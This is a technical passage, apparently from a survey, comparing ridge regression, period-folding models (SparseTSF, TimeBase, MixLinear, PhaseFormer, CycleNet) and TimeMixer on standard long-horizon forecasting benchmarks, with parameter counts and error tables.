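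FITS learns its constants slowly, which seems to help by accident on ETTh1 at H = 720. Ridge regression gets most of the same gain with a deliberate penalty. With λ = 25,000, it lowered the normalised OLS error on ETTh1 from 0.460 to 0.436 at H = 720, and from 0.375 to 0.366 at H = 96, where the error for FITS was 0.377. On the larger datasets, with λ = 500, the penalty made almost no difference. Toner and Darlow set both values of λ by hand and leave a search on validation data to future work.

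The proof does not cover models that restrict the matrix, as FITS does with its frequency filter. Ait Yahia and colleagues show that models such as SparseTSF, which fold the window into a table with one row per cycle, can also represent only some of the linear maps. The proof also does not establish which model in a class forecasts best. *Characteristic Root Analysis and Regularization for Linear Time Series Forecasting* studies this question through characteristic roots, the numbers that determine whether the patterns a linear model continues will grow, fade or persist. On noise-free series, these roots govern a linear model's long-term behaviour, which helps explain the effects of window normalisation and channel independence.

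The exact solution also gives a rough limit on what linear models can do. In Toner and Darlow's comparison, ridge regression had a lower error than PatchTST in 21 of the 32 settings and tied in two. PatchTST won the other nine, including all four on Traffic, where its error at H = 96 was 0.360 against 0.385 for ridge. Better training cannot close that gap, because the formula already finds the best fit to nearly ten million windows. To close it, a linear forecaster would need different inputs, a different look-back or separate weights for each channel.

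### Searching for the best ridge regression

In *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026) kept ridge regression as the model and searched systematically over context length (the look-back), normalisation, penalty strength and data augmentation on the eight standard benchmarks. Each fit has a closed-form solution, so trying another setting takes little compute.

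The best look-back window varied widely between series and did not always grow with the horizon. Huang and colleagues fitted a power law in which the best look-back is proportional to the horizon raised to an exponent, which was +0.46 on ETTm2 and −0.19 on Exchange and Traffic. Going from 96 to 720 steps ahead therefore multiplies the best look-back by about 2.5 on ETTm2 but shortens it by about a third on Traffic. The usual practice of giving every dataset the same window, or lengthening it with the horizon, makes linear models somewhat less accurate.

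Normalising by only the most recent part of the window, with its length chosen by the search, was almost always best. This is a compromise between RLinear, which normalises by the whole window, and NLinear, which uses only the last value. By the same algebra as before, subtracting any average of the window gives a weight matrix whose rows sum to 1, so the choice doesn't change which weight matrices are possible. It matters because the penalty shrinks the fitted weights towards zero, and when the penalty is very strong, the forecast becomes whatever average the model subtracted. For the window 20, 22, 21, 24, that is 21.75 with the whole window, 22.5 with the last two values and 24 with the last one. The recent average is thus a better guess to fall back on when the data cannot support a more detailed forecast.

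Series in the same dataset often needed different settings. Sharing everything across channels worked best on some datasets, fitting each channel separately worked best on others, and some fell in between.

The resulting models beat earlier linear forecasters on most combinations of dataset and horizon, and beat the Transformer, MLP and convolutional baselines on six of the eight benchmarks. The table compares their scores, which appear to be for H = 96, with the ridge regression and PatchTST scores from the 2024 paper.

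| Dataset | Ridge, fixed settings | Ridge, searched settings | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.366 | 0.369 | 0.372 |
| ETTh2 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.276 |
| ETTm1 | 0.307 | 0.297 | 0.303 |
| ETTm2 | 0.161 | 0.160 | 0.166 |
| Weather | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.148 |
| Electricity | 0.133 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Traffic | 0.385 | 0.379 | 0.360 |
| Exchange | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.093 |

At this horizon the search improved on the fixed settings by at most 5%, and on ETTh1 it did slightly worse. So a plain ridge regression with one sensible window was close to the best tuning could achieve on these data. PatchTST still leads on Traffic and, barely, on Electricity, the two datasets with the most channels. The score of 0.081 on Exchange equals the error from repeating the last value.

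Tuned regression also does well outside the eight datasets. According to *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks*, a carefully tuned linear regression beats both iTransformer (a Transformer that treats each channel as one token) and Chronos Base (a pretrained forecasting model). The paper concludes that benchmarks need stronger baselines and more series with nonlinear behaviour.

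### Whether per-series tuning is still simple

A ridge regression tuned for each series is simple to run. The weights come from a formula, each forecast is still one matrix multiplication, and you can tell from the chosen settings how much history a series needs. Huang and colleagues value the search for those settings partly as a diagnostic of the data.

On Electricity at L = H = 720, a linear forecaster with a separate matrix for each channel has about four times as many weights as PatchTST with common library settings. The extra weights require more storage and training data, but each forecast takes the same amount of arithmetic as with one shared matrix.

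Tuning also requires data, and the validation period on Electricity holds fewer than four non-overlapping horizons of 720 steps. A search that compares dozens of settings for one customer on so little data will sometimes pick a setting that did well by chance. Sharing settings across customers reduces this risk, which may be part of why full separation was not always best.

The comparison also depends on whether the competitors were tuned as carefully. In *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, Abdelmalak, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) found that leaving the look-back untuned can reverse the ranking of models, and that tuning it for each task puts PatchTST and other channel-independent models back at the top. If a tuned regression beats a Transformer with default settings, the result shows that tuning matters but is much weaker evidence about attention. Huang and colleagues' best-supported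 claim is that preprocessing can replace much of a large model's capacity. Their method is mathematically simple and takes little compute to run, but it moves some of the complexity from the network into the search.

### Automating the search

*TS-RSI* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) tests how much language models contribute when they search for improvements to a closed-form forecaster. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, here a loop in which a language model proposes a change, receives the validation error and proposes another. The study compares each loop with a simple hand-designed rule that gives the forecaster the same kind of structure. It covers 12 datasets with a 96-step window: the usual ones except Exchange, a solar power dataset, and four sets of traffic sensor readings called PEMS, which have 288 readings a day.

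The forecaster is a closed-form version of CycleNet, a 2024 model built around repeating cycles. It first computes each channel's average value at every point of a cycle with P steps:

$$Q_c(\phi) = \text{mean of } x_{\tau,c} \text{ over training steps with } \tau \bmod P = \phi$$

The model subtracts this profile from the window and normalises the remainder. It then forecasts the remainder with a ridge-fitted matrix shared by all channels and adds the profile back at the future steps. Suppose a road sensor usually reads 50 at 8:00 on Mondays, and on Sunday evening its readings are 3 above normal. If the matrix continues that excess, the forecast for Monday at 8:00 is 53.

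The cycle model is outside the classes in Toner and Darlow's table because it uses the time of each step as well as the values in the window. The 96-step window covers only eight hours of PEMS data, so a linear map of the window has no information about the same time on other days. On PEMS07, RLinear's published error is 0.505, averaged over horizons of 12 to 96 steps, and the cycle model with a daily profile scores 0.141.

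In one arm of the study, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a forecasting program for each dataset. Instead of relying on the program's weights, Miao and colleagues used its intermediate results, such as a trend or a daily profile, as inputs to another ridge regression that corrects the cycle model's errors. At any horizon where the correction did not lower the validation error, the system kept the uncorrected forecast. The trivial competitor used no language model and picked a daily or a weekly cycle, whichever had the lower validation error. The table gives the average MSE over four horizons.

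| Dataset | Default cycle | With the written program | Daily or weekly cycle, by validation | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 0.146 | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.113 |
| PEMS07 | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| PEMS08 | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.150 |
| Solar | 0.248 | 0.233 | 0.248 | 0.233 |
| Traffic | 0.486 | 0.483 | 0.486 | 0.428 |
| Weather | 0.293 | 0.340 | 0.293 | 0.258 |

The program cut the error on the three PEMS datasets by 14 to 27%, but just choosing between two cycles cut it by 16 to 43%. The default profile for PEMS was daily, while road traffic follows a weekly pattern, and the program mainly helped by restoring that pattern. Solar was the only dataset where it gave a gain that the cycle choice did not. On Weather, one of the four datasets on which Miao and colleagues developed the method, it raised the error by 16%, because the validation data did not contain the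 drift that came later.

Five ways of using more language-model calls for further improvement, and a separate ten-round loop, improved the median result by at most 0.8%. One loop replaced its starting program on seven datasets, and on five of them the gain was smaller on test data than on validation data.

The language model did better on a narrower task. In the other arm, it chose only the cycle length, from six candidates between no cycle and 14 days, and received the validation error after each attempt. It always tried one day first, which was wrong for several datasets, and in 30 of 36 runs it tried a week next. With two or three attempts, its choices were 4 to 7% more accurate than random search, and after three they matched the trivial competitor. The language-model calls for the whole search cost 0.24 yuan, a few US cents.

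Miao and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the same held-out datasets in all nine experiments weakens their evidence, although they wrote down the method and success criteria before each one. They also devised the daily-or-weekly rule after seeing that the written programs relied on weekly profiles. The rule's advantage on PEMS is too large to come from reusing the datasets alone, but the small differences elsewhere are less certain.

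The loop also failed when it had to make a second choice, whether to remove the profile before or after normalising the window. The language model started with the wrong answer to both questions and mostly varied the cycle length. After four attempts, its error was 20% higher than the trivial competitor's and 6.8% higher than random search's. On PEMS, the best settings that normalised first had errors 76 to 149% higher than the best settings that removed the profile first, yet 3 of the 12 runs had not tried removing the profile first after six attempts.

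## SparseTSF, TimeBase and PhaseFormer: a few hundred parameters

A linear forecaster trained on hourly data learns large weights in stripes 24 steps apart. Several models published since 2024 build these stripes into their design and learn only the values along them. This can take fewer than 1,000 parameters, compared with 519,120 for the full linear map at L = H = 720.

### Folding a window by its period

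Period folding arranges the look-back window as a table with one row per cycle. Suppose a cycle lasts six steps and the window holds four cycles, so L = 24. The last two rows below are forecasts.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Cycle 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Cycle 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Cycle 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
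| *Forecast, cycle 5* | 6 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| *Forecast, cycle 6* | 7 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 8 |

Each column holds the readings at one point in the cycle, called a phase. A folded forecaster treats each column as a short series and extends them all with the same weights. For cycle 5, the weights on the four past cycles are 0, 0, −1 and 2, so the first column gives 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 and the fourth gives 2 × 12 − 11 = 13. For cycle 6, the weights are 0, 0, −2 and 3. Eight weights therefore forecast all twelve steps, whereas an ordinary linear map from 24 steps to 12 has 288 weights.

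The folded forecaster is still a linear map, but with most of its weights fixed at zero. If A is the small matrix and w the period, the full matrix is

$$W = A \otimes I_w$$

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of A becomes a w × w block, with that entry along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Folding divides the number of weights by w², which is 36 in the example and 576 for hourly data with a daily cycle.

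Folding doesn't reduce accuracy on a series that repeats exactly. Li and colleagues used copying matrices to prove that a linear layer can forecast any cycle, and these matrices are all folded maps, as is any average of them. The seasonal naive forecast is also a folded map, with a 1 in the last column of A and zeros elsewhere. But a folded map forecasts each value only from readings at the same point in the cycle, so the forecast for 9:00 tomorrow cannot use the reading from 8:00 today.

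### SparseTSF

*SparseTSF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, ICML 2024) builds a forecaster around this idea. The model subtracts the window's mean and smooths the result with a short filter. It then folds the window, multiplies every column by the same small matrix, unfolds the output and adds the mean back.

The filter makes up for a weakness of plain folding. With one reading per day behind each forecast, a single outlier would pass straight into the result. SparseTSF therefore adds to each value a weighted sum of the 25 values centred on it, using the same 25 learned weights at every position. Neither the filter nor the matrix has constants, so the parameter count is

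$$\left\lfloor \frac{L}{w}\right\rfloor\left\lfloor \frac{H}{w}\right\rfloor+2\left\lfloor \frac{w}{2}\right\rfloor+1$$

With L = H = 720 and w = 24, the input window and the forecast each fold into 30 rows, so the model has 30 × 30 + 25 = 925 parameters. At L = H = 96 it has 41.

SparseTSF has about 560 times fewer parameters than a full linear map but does only 13 times less arithmetic, because it reuses its weights. For each channel, it applies the 900 matrix weights to 24 columns and the 25 filter weights at 720 positions, which takes 39,600 multiplications, compared with 518,400 for a full linear map. It also trains more slowly than DLinear. On Electricity, Lin and colleagues measured 31 seconds per pass through the training data for SparseTSF, 25 for DLinear with a 336-step window and 35 for FITS.

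Lin and colleagues argue that folding loses little when a series is the sum of an exactly repeating part and a trend. Within one column, the repeating part is the same number in every row, so the shared matrix only has to forecast how the trend moves from one cycle to the next. In the table above, the columns differ by fixed offsets and all rise by 1 per cycle, so one set of weights fits them all.

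The argument depends on two conditions that real data meet only roughly. First, each row of A must sum to 1 to preserve the repeating part. If a row summed to 0.9, a column that stood 10 above the window's mean would be forecast at 9 above it. Subtracting the mean does not enforce this condition, since it removes the same number from every column, so the model has to learn it in training. Second, the trend must behave the same way at every hour, because one shared matrix cannot let an unusual night-time reading persist while an unusual noon reading fades.

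SparseTSF can also capture a second, longer cycle if the input window is long enough. Traffic has a weekly cycle as well as a daily one, and after a daily fold each column still repeats every seven rows. A 720-step window gives 30 rows, so the matrix can capture the weekly cycle by putting weight on the reading from seven rows back. A 96-step window gives only four rows. At H = 96, SparseTSF's error on Traffic was 0.672 with a 96-step window, 0.455 with 192 steps, which cover eight days, and 0.383 with 720.

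The MSEs below come from runs with corrected test code. The old code dropped some test windows, which made SparseTSF's error on ETTh2 look too low. At H = 336, that error rose from 0.312 to 0.359 after the fix.

| Dataset | H | SparseTSF | FITS | DLinear | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 96 | 0.362 | 0.382 | 0.384 | 0.385 |
| ETTh1 | 720 | 0.426 | 0.433 | 0.504 | 0.456 |
| ETTh2 | 96 | 0.294 | 0.272 | 0.282 | 0.274 |
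| ETTh2 | 720 | 0.383 | 0.378 | 0.588 | 0.391 |
| Electricity | 96 | 0.138 | 0.145 | 0.140 | 0.129 |
| Electricity | 720 | 0.205 | 0.212 | 0.204 | 0.210 |
| Traffic | 96 | 0.389 | 0.398 | 0.413 | 0.366 |
| Traffic | 720 | 0.448 | 0.457 | 0.466 | 0.457 |

SparseTSF is clearly best on ETTh1 and slightly behind FITS on ETTh2. Both models beat DLinear on Traffic mostly because they use longer windows. PatchTST is still ahead at the short horizon on the two large datasets.

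The small matrix also transfers well. Lin and colleagues trained models on ETTh2 and tested them on ETTh1, using the older test code. At H = 96 SparseTSF scored 0.370, close to the 0.359 it reached when trained on ETTh1, while FITS scored 0.419, DLinear 0.430 and PatchTST 0.449. Even when trained on Electricity, SparseTSF scored 0.373 on ETTh1. This makes sense because its weights describe how a reading carries forward from day to day, while the shape of the day comes from the input window.

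Folding also helped larger networks, but not enough to make them worth using here. It cut a plain Transformer's error on ETTh1 at H = 96 from 0.697 to 0.406, still above the 0.359 of a folded linear layer.

### TimeBase and MixLinear

*TimeBase* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, ICML 2025) replaces the 30 × 30 matrix with two smaller layers. The design assumes that long time series tend to have low-rank structure, meaning that a few basic patterns, added in different proportions, account for most of the data. The first layer reduces each column of 30 past values to six numbers, and the second expands those six into 30 future values. The first layer has 30 × 6 weights and 6 constants, and the second has 6 × 30 weights and 30 constants, for a total of 186 + 210 = 396 parameters. During training, a penalty keeps the six numbers from duplicating each other.

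The layers have no nonlinear function between them, so they amount to a single 30 × 30 matrix of rank at most six, plus constants. TimeBase has no smoothing filter. Leaving it out saves more arithmetic than the smaller matrix does. On Electricity at L = H = 720, TimeBase needs 2.8 million MACs and takes 0.98 milliseconds per forecast on a CPU, compared with 12.7 million MACs and 2.59 milliseconds for SparseTSF.

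TimeBase's compression to six numbers saves parameters only at long horizons. At H = 96 the forecast has four rows, so a direct 30 × 4 matrix has only 120 weights. TimeBase has 214 parameters at this horizon, and SparseTSF has 145.

The loss in accuracy is small. In *PhaseFormer*, Niu, Deng and Tong (2025) ran TimeBase and SparseTSF with a 720-step window and averaged the scores over the four horizons. TimeBase scored 0.404 on ETTh1, 0.167 on Electricity and 0.418 on Traffic, and SparseTSF scored 0.406, 0.168 and 0.413. TimeBase did better on Weather, at 0.227 against 0.243.

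*MixLinear* (Ma, Luo and Sha, ICLR 2026) uses even fewer parameters, 176 at L = H = 720. It samples the series once per cycle, as SparseTSF does, and sends the result down two paths. One path cuts it into short segments and applies a small linear layer within segments and another across them. The other path takes the Fourier transform, compresses it to two complex numbers and expands it again. The model adds the two outputs.

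The figure of 176 probably counts each complex weight once, because the two compression matrices that Ma and colleagues describe would alone contain 240 real numbers. Fewer parameters do not always mean less arithmetic. At H = 96 on Electricity, MixLinear needs 7.7 million MACs and SparseTSF needs 6.7 million. MixLinear needs fewer only at the two longest horizons.

On Electricity and Traffic, MixLinear's errors were within about 2.5% of SparseTSF's and usually slightly higher. On ETTh1, they were up to 5% lower. Its largest gain was on Exchange, where it cut the error at H = 96 by 16%, from 0.105 to 0.088. But repeating the last value gives a lower error, 0.081, so MixLinear probably beat SparseTSF because it has fewer weights with which to fit a cycle that isn't in the data.

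### The folded map without any training tricks

These published scores combine the effects of folding, filters, learning rates and stopping rules. In November 2026 Ait Yahia and colleagues isolated the folding by fitting it with ridge regression, as they did for the frequency cutoff.

They gave every model 720 past steps, subtracted each window's mean, pooled all channels and scored every test window at H = 96 and H = 720. They compared the folded map, with no smoothing filter, against the full linear map and the seasonal naive forecast. For each fit they chose the ridge penalty from six values using the validation data, and widening that range changed none of their conclusions. To save computation they trained on every second window of the hourly data and every fourth window of the 15-minute and 10-minute data.

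The folded map uses a period of 24 on hourly data, so it has 120 weights at H = 96 and 900 at H = 720, compared with 69,120 and 518,400 for the full map.

| Dataset | H | Seasonal naive | Folded map | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 96 | 0.512 | 0.371 | 0.373 |
| ETTh1 | 720 | 0.655 | 0.426 | 0.434 |
| ETTh2 | 96 | 0.391 | 0.293 | 0.271 |
| ETTh2 | 720 | 0.525 | 0.383 | 0.384 |
| Electricity | 96 | 0.321 | 0.140 | 0.133 |
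| Electricity | 720 | 0.367 | 0.206 | 0.203 |
| Traffic | 96 | 1.217 | 0.393 | 0.385 |
| Traffic | 720 | 1.185 | 0.451 | 0.449 |

At H = 720, the folded map has 576 times fewer weights than the full map, and its error is at most 1.5% higher on all four datasets. On ETTh1 its error is 2% lower, presumably because the full map has enough weights to fit noise in a single year of training data. At H = 96, folding raises the error by 2% on Traffic, 5% on Electricity and 8% on ETTh2.

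The seasonal naive forecast is a folded map that copies the latest cycle, and its error on ETTh1 at H = 720 is 0.655. Learning the map's 900 weights, 30 in each row, lets the forecast average many days and drift back towards the window's mean, which lowers the error by 35%, to 0.426. The full map's other 517,500 weights do not improve the forecast on this dataset.

The folded map also scores very close to the trained SparseTSF. The largest gap in these eight rows is 0.009 (0.371 against 0.362 on ETTh1 at H = 96), and most are 0.003 or less. So the smoothing filter adds little on hourly data, and SparseTSF's accuracy comes almost entirely from the fold.

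### Where folding fails

Folding does much worse on data with finer sampling or without a cycle. The periods in this table differ by dataset because a period has to divide 720. 48 steps cover half a day in the 15-minute ETTm2 data and a third of a day in the 10-minute Weather data. On Exchange, the naive forecast repeats the last value.

| Dataset | H | Period | Naive | Folded map (weights) | Full map |
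|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2 | 96 | 48 | 0.263 | 0.198 (30) | 0.162 |
| ETTm2 | 720 | 48 | 0.471 | 0.362 (225) | 0.351 |
| Weather | 96 | 48 | 0.317 | 0.214 (30) | 0.168 |
| Weather | 720 | 144 | 0.443 | 0.348 (25) | 0.320 |
| Exchange | 96 | 24 | 0.081 | 0.105 (120) | 0.084 |
| Exchange | 720 | 24 | 0.810 | 0.968 (900) | 0.916 |

At H = 96 the folded map's error is 22% above the full map's on ETTm2 and 27% above it on Weather. The likely reason is that folding prevents the forecast from using the most recent readings directly. With a period of 48 on ETTm2, the forecast for the next quarter of an hour can use the reading from twelve hours before it, but not the one from fifteen minutes before. The same problem occurs on hourly data, and SparseTSF's filter only partly fixes it. For the next hour's forecast, the latest reading the filter covers is twelve hours before the target, so the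 eleven readings after that affect the forecast only through the window's mean. Recent readings matter less for a target several days away, which explains why folding raises the error less at H = 720.

A shorter period brings the recent readings back. On Weather, folding by two steps came within 0.5% of the full map at both horizons. Lin and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by trial and used a period of 4 for SparseTSF on ETTm1, ETTm2 and Weather. With that period, SparseTSF scored 0.165 on ETTm2 at H = 96, about the same as PatchTST's 0.166. But at L = H = 720, a period of 4 requires a 180 × 180 matrix, which brings the model to 32,405 parameters. The headline figure of under 1,000 parameters applies to hourly data.

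Lin and colleagues also varied the period on ETTh1 and found SparseTSF fairly tolerant, with average errors of 0.405, 0.400, 0.394 and 0.402 for periods of 6, 12, 24 and 48. These results give little evidence about the effect of choosing a wrong period, because 6 and 12 divide the day evenly, so models with those periods can represent everything the 24-step model can, using more weights. A period of 23 or 25 would be a much harsher test because it would drift out of step with the day.

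On the Exchange dataset, repeating the last value beats every map that Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted. Folding increases the error, since most of its forecasts cannot use the last value. When the team allowed stronger penalties, these did better on the validation data but raised the full map's test error at H = 720 from 0.916 to 1.10. The exchange rates evidently behaved differently in the validation and test periods.

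### PhaseFormer: exchange between times of day

A folded linear map forecasts each time of day separately. If this morning's demand was unusually high, that affects this evening's forecast only through the mean and any smoothing filter. PhaseFormer, which appeared at ICLR 2026, adds a small attention step that passes information between times of day.

PhaseFormer folds the window and compresses each column, a "phase token", into a short list of numbers, eight in the smallest version. It adds a learned code for the time of day. The columns then exchange information by attention through four or eight learned "routers". Each router takes a weighted average over all the columns, and each column then takes a weighted average over the routers. A final linear layer, shared by all columns, turns each list into future values. The attention step makes PhaseFormer nonlinear.

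Routers avoid comparing every column with every other. With 24 hourly columns, eight routers reduce the number of comparisons only from full attention's 576 to 384. With 96 columns of 15-minute data, they reduce it by a factor of six.

Niu and colleagues prefer columns to patches (rows) because, they argue, columns are more stable. On Traffic, two principal components, or basic patterns, explain over 90% of the variation among columns, while patches need more than eleven. Part of this difference is almost automatic, because the readings in a column of periodic data are similar, so their level alone describes most of the column. Niu and colleagues also prove that if every day's pattern changes in the same way, for instance because the rush hour moves from 8:00 to 9:00, the patches take on a new shape but the columns are still combinations of the same day-to-day histories. Weights that act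 on columns should therefore still work after such a change.

They tested the exchange step by replacing it. The table gives MSEs, apparently for H = 96.

| Dataset | Routers | Full attention | Linear mixing of columns | No exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.170 | 0.191 |
| Electricity | 0.129 | 0.130 | 0.140 | 0.142 |
| Traffic | 0.372 | 0.379 | 0.384 | 0.389 |

Without any exchange between columns, PhaseFormer scores the same as SparseTSF on Traffic. Mixing the columns with a linear layer brings it to about the level of a full linear map on Weather (0.168) and Traffic (0.385), as expected, because mixing restores the connections that folding removed. Routers improve the scores by a further 12% on Weather, 8% on Electricity and 3% on Traffic, which is evidence that weights that depend on the window help.

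It is less clear why the routers help. On Weather, much of what they learn may be how to distinguish types of channel, since RLinear also improved there when each channel had its own weights.

PhaseFormer's smallest version has 1,716 parameters at L = 720 and H = 96, though the size of the version that produced its Traffic scores is disputed. In the 720-step comparison, PhaseFormer averaged 0.386 on Traffic and 0.160 on Electricity, ahead of SparseTSF, TimeBase and the Transformers. On the ETT datasets, where the few, similar series have little information to exchange, it was level with the two smaller models except on ETTm1 (0.346 against 0.356 for TimeBase). Niu and colleagues note that the design assumes the cycle stays stable across the input window and the forecast horizon.

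### CycleNet: storing the cycle

Folded models take the cycle from the input window, so the window has to be long enough to contain it. CycleNet, from largely the same group as SparseTSF, stores the cycle in its parameters and learns it by gradient descent, together with the linear layer or small MLP that forecasts the remainder. Miao and colleagues used a closed-form version that directly computes each channel's average profile over the cycle.

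CycleNet's stored cycle has one number per phase and channel, so a daily cycle for the seven channels of ETTh1 takes only 168 numbers. But its linear layer is full-size, which brings the total to 519,288 parameters at L = H = 720. CycleNet also needs the time of day at which each window starts, which SparseTSF and TimeBase do not.

CycleNet clearly outperforms SparseTSF when the window is short. With 96 past steps on Traffic, less than a week, its linear version averages 0.486 over the four horizons, according to the released logs that Ait Yahia and colleagues compiled. SparseTSF averages 0.635. The SparseTSF figure comes from the older test code, but the correction moved its Traffic scores by only about 0.01. With 720 steps, CycleNet averages 0.406 and SparseTSF 0.405, because the window then holds four full weeks and SparseTSF can extract the weekly cycle from it.

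## TimeMixer and other forecasters built from small neural networks

PhaseFormer's lead on Weather, Electricity and Traffic suggests that, on larger datasets, a forecaster benefits when its weights can change with the window. Attention allows this, and so does an MLP, which is simpler. Several forecasters use MLPs and no attention. The best known is TimeMixer, which applies MLPs to copies of the window at several sampling rates.

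### N-BEATS, TSMixer and TiDE

N-BEATS, which Oreshkin and colleagues presented at ICLR 2020, is a stack of MLP blocks. Each block takes a window and produces a reconstruction of it and a partial forecast. The next block receives the window minus the reconstruction, and the model adds up the partial forecasts. If the window is 12, 15, 12, 15 and the first block reconstructs a flat 13.5, the second block receives −1.5, 1.5, −1.5, 1.5 and only has to forecast the alternation. In the interpretable version, each MLP outputs a few coefficients that scale fixed polynomials for the trend or fixed waves for the cycles. A later variant, N-HiTS, also samples the window at several rates.

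TSMixer (2023) treats the window as a table with one row per time step and one column per channel. One MLP runs down each column and combines time steps, with the same weights for every channel. Another runs along each row and combines channels, with the same weights for every time step. The model alternates the two, and a final layer maps the result to the horizon. (A different model with the same name, from IBM, is the basis of Tiny Time Mixers, a group of small pretrained forecasters.)

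TiDE (2023) forecasts each channel separately. An MLP encoder compresses the channel's window together with covariates (side information such as the day of the week), and an MLP decoder expands the result into the forecast.

These models are small only in comparison with some Transformers. Ait Yahia and colleagues counted their parameters with the default settings of a common code library and seven channels:

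| Model | L = H = 96 | L = H = 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 9,312 | 519,120 |
| TSMixer | 222,510 | 2,011,518 |
| TiDE | 2,534,141 | 10,729,133 |
| iTransformer | 6,404,704 | 7,044,304 |
| PatchTST | 6,903,904 | 39,492,304 |

At L = H = 720, TiDE is larger than iTransformer.

### One window at four resolutions

Wang, Wu and colleagues introduced TimeMixer at ICLR 2024. The second author, Haixu Wu, had led the work on Autoformer. The model is based on the idea that different patterns appear at different sampling rates. Hourly traffic counts show the rush hours, while daily averages hide them and show the effect of holidays.

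TimeMixer first averages neighbouring steps in pairs, then averages the result in pairs, and so on. The window 4, 6, 5, 9, 8, 2, 1, 5 becomes 5, 7, 5, 3, then 6, 4, then 5. For long-horizon forecasts, Wang and colleagues average three times, so a 96-step window gives four series, with 96, 48, 24 and 12 steps. An embedding layer then turns each time step into a list of features (16 on ETTh1).

Next come two identical blocks that exchange information between the resolutions. Each block splits every series x_m into a seasonal part s_m and a trend t_m with a moving average, as Autoformer does. Here m = 0 is the finest series and m = 3 the coarsest. The block then updates the parts in order:

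$$s_m \leftarrow s_m + f_m(s_{m-1}) \quad (m=1,2,3)$$

$$t_m \leftarrow t_m + g_m(t_{m+1}) \quad (m=2,1,0)$$

$$x_m \leftarrow x_m + \mathrm{FF}(s_m+t_m)$$

Each f and g is a small MLP applied along the time dimension, with two linear layers separated by GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. FF is an MLP that combines the features at each time step.

TimeMixer passes seasonal detail from fine series to coarse ones, and trend information from coarse series to fine ones. Wang and colleagues argue that long cycles consist of short ones, as a week of traffic consists of seven days, so a coarse series needs the detail that averaging removed. For trends, they regard fine detail as noise and use the smoother series to guide the others.

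The seasonal pass can restore information that averaging removes. If the fine seasonal part is 1, −1, 1, −1, its pairwise averages are 0, 0, so the coarse series loses the alternation. If we ignore the GELU, a mixing layer with weights 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0 for the first coarse step outputs 1, which gives the coarse series a value that reflects the alternation.

After the blocks, each resolution makes its own forecast of the full horizon, and the model adds the four together:

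$$\hat{y}=\sum_{m=0}^{3}\mathrm{Predictor}_m(x_m)$$

Each predictor applies one linear layer over time and then combines the features into one value per future step. For one channel of ETTh1 with H = 96, the shapes are as follows (time steps × features):

| Stage | Finest | Second | Third | Coarsest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged window | 96 | 48 | 24 | 12 |
| After the embedding | 96 × 16 | 48 × 16 | 24 × 16 | 12 × 16 |
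| Seasonal part receives | – | 96 → 48 | 48 → 24 | 24 → 12 |
| Trend receives | 48 → 96 | 24 → 48 | 12 → 24 | – |
| After each block | 96 × 16 | 48 × 16 | 24 × 16 | 12 × 16 |
| Predictor, over time | 96 → 96 | 48 → 96 | 24 → 96 | 12 → 96 |
| Partial forecast | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

The paper is ambiguous about whether the model mixes channels. In its equations, the embedding maps all C channels at a time step to the features, and the predictors map the features back to C channels, which would mix the channels. But Wang and colleagues say that they mix only over time and leave mixing over channels to future work, and Ait Yahia and colleagues classify the model as channel-independent.

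Pairwise averaging, the moving-average split, the predictors and the final sum are all linear. Without the GELU functions, TimeMixer would reduce to a single linear map, as DLinear does. For instance, a predictor applied to the 12-step series is a linear map of the original input that gives the same weight to every reading in a block of eight. The nonlinear layers therefore provide all of TimeMixer's expressive power beyond that of a linear model, and the rest of the multi-resolution design can only influence which solution training reaches.

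Averaging is also a crude way to lower the sampling rate. Zhang (2025), who proposes a rival model called DPWMixer, objects that it permanently loses fast changes and causes aliasing, in which a fast cycle shows up as a slower one. For example, the series 3, 0, 0 repeated four times has a cycle of three steps, but its pairwise averages are 1.5, 1.5, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 0, which repeat every six original steps.

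The objection is correct for each coarse series, but TimeMixer also keeps the original window, so the model as a whole loses no information. When Wang and colleagues replaced averaging with a learned convolution, the error on ETTm1 at H = 336 fell only from 0.390 to 0.387. The distortion therefore seems to add little error on these data.

### Results with a 96-step window

In the main comparison, Wang and colleagues gave every model 96 past steps and averaged the results of three runs. The Solar-Energy dataset has 137 channels of solar power readings taken every ten minutes. The table gives the MSE averaged over the four horizons.

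| Dataset | TimeMixer | PatchTST | TimesNet | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.240 | 0.265 | 0.251 | 0.265 |
| Solar-Energy | 0.216 | 0.287 | 0.403 | 0.330 |
| Electricity | 0.182 | 0.216 | 0.193 | 0.225 |
| Traffic | 0.484 | 0.529 | 0.620 | 0.625 |
| ETTh1 | 0.447 | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.461 |
| ETTh2 | 0.364 | 0.391 | 0.414 | 0.563 |
| ETTm1 | 0.381 | 0.406 | 0.400 | 0.404 |
| ETTm2 | 0.275 | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.354 |

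TimeMixer scored best on every dataset, beating PatchTST by 9% on Weather and 25% on Solar-Energy. Most of its leads were larger than the variation between runs, but on Electricity the standard deviation of its score (0.017) was larger than its lead over TimesNet.

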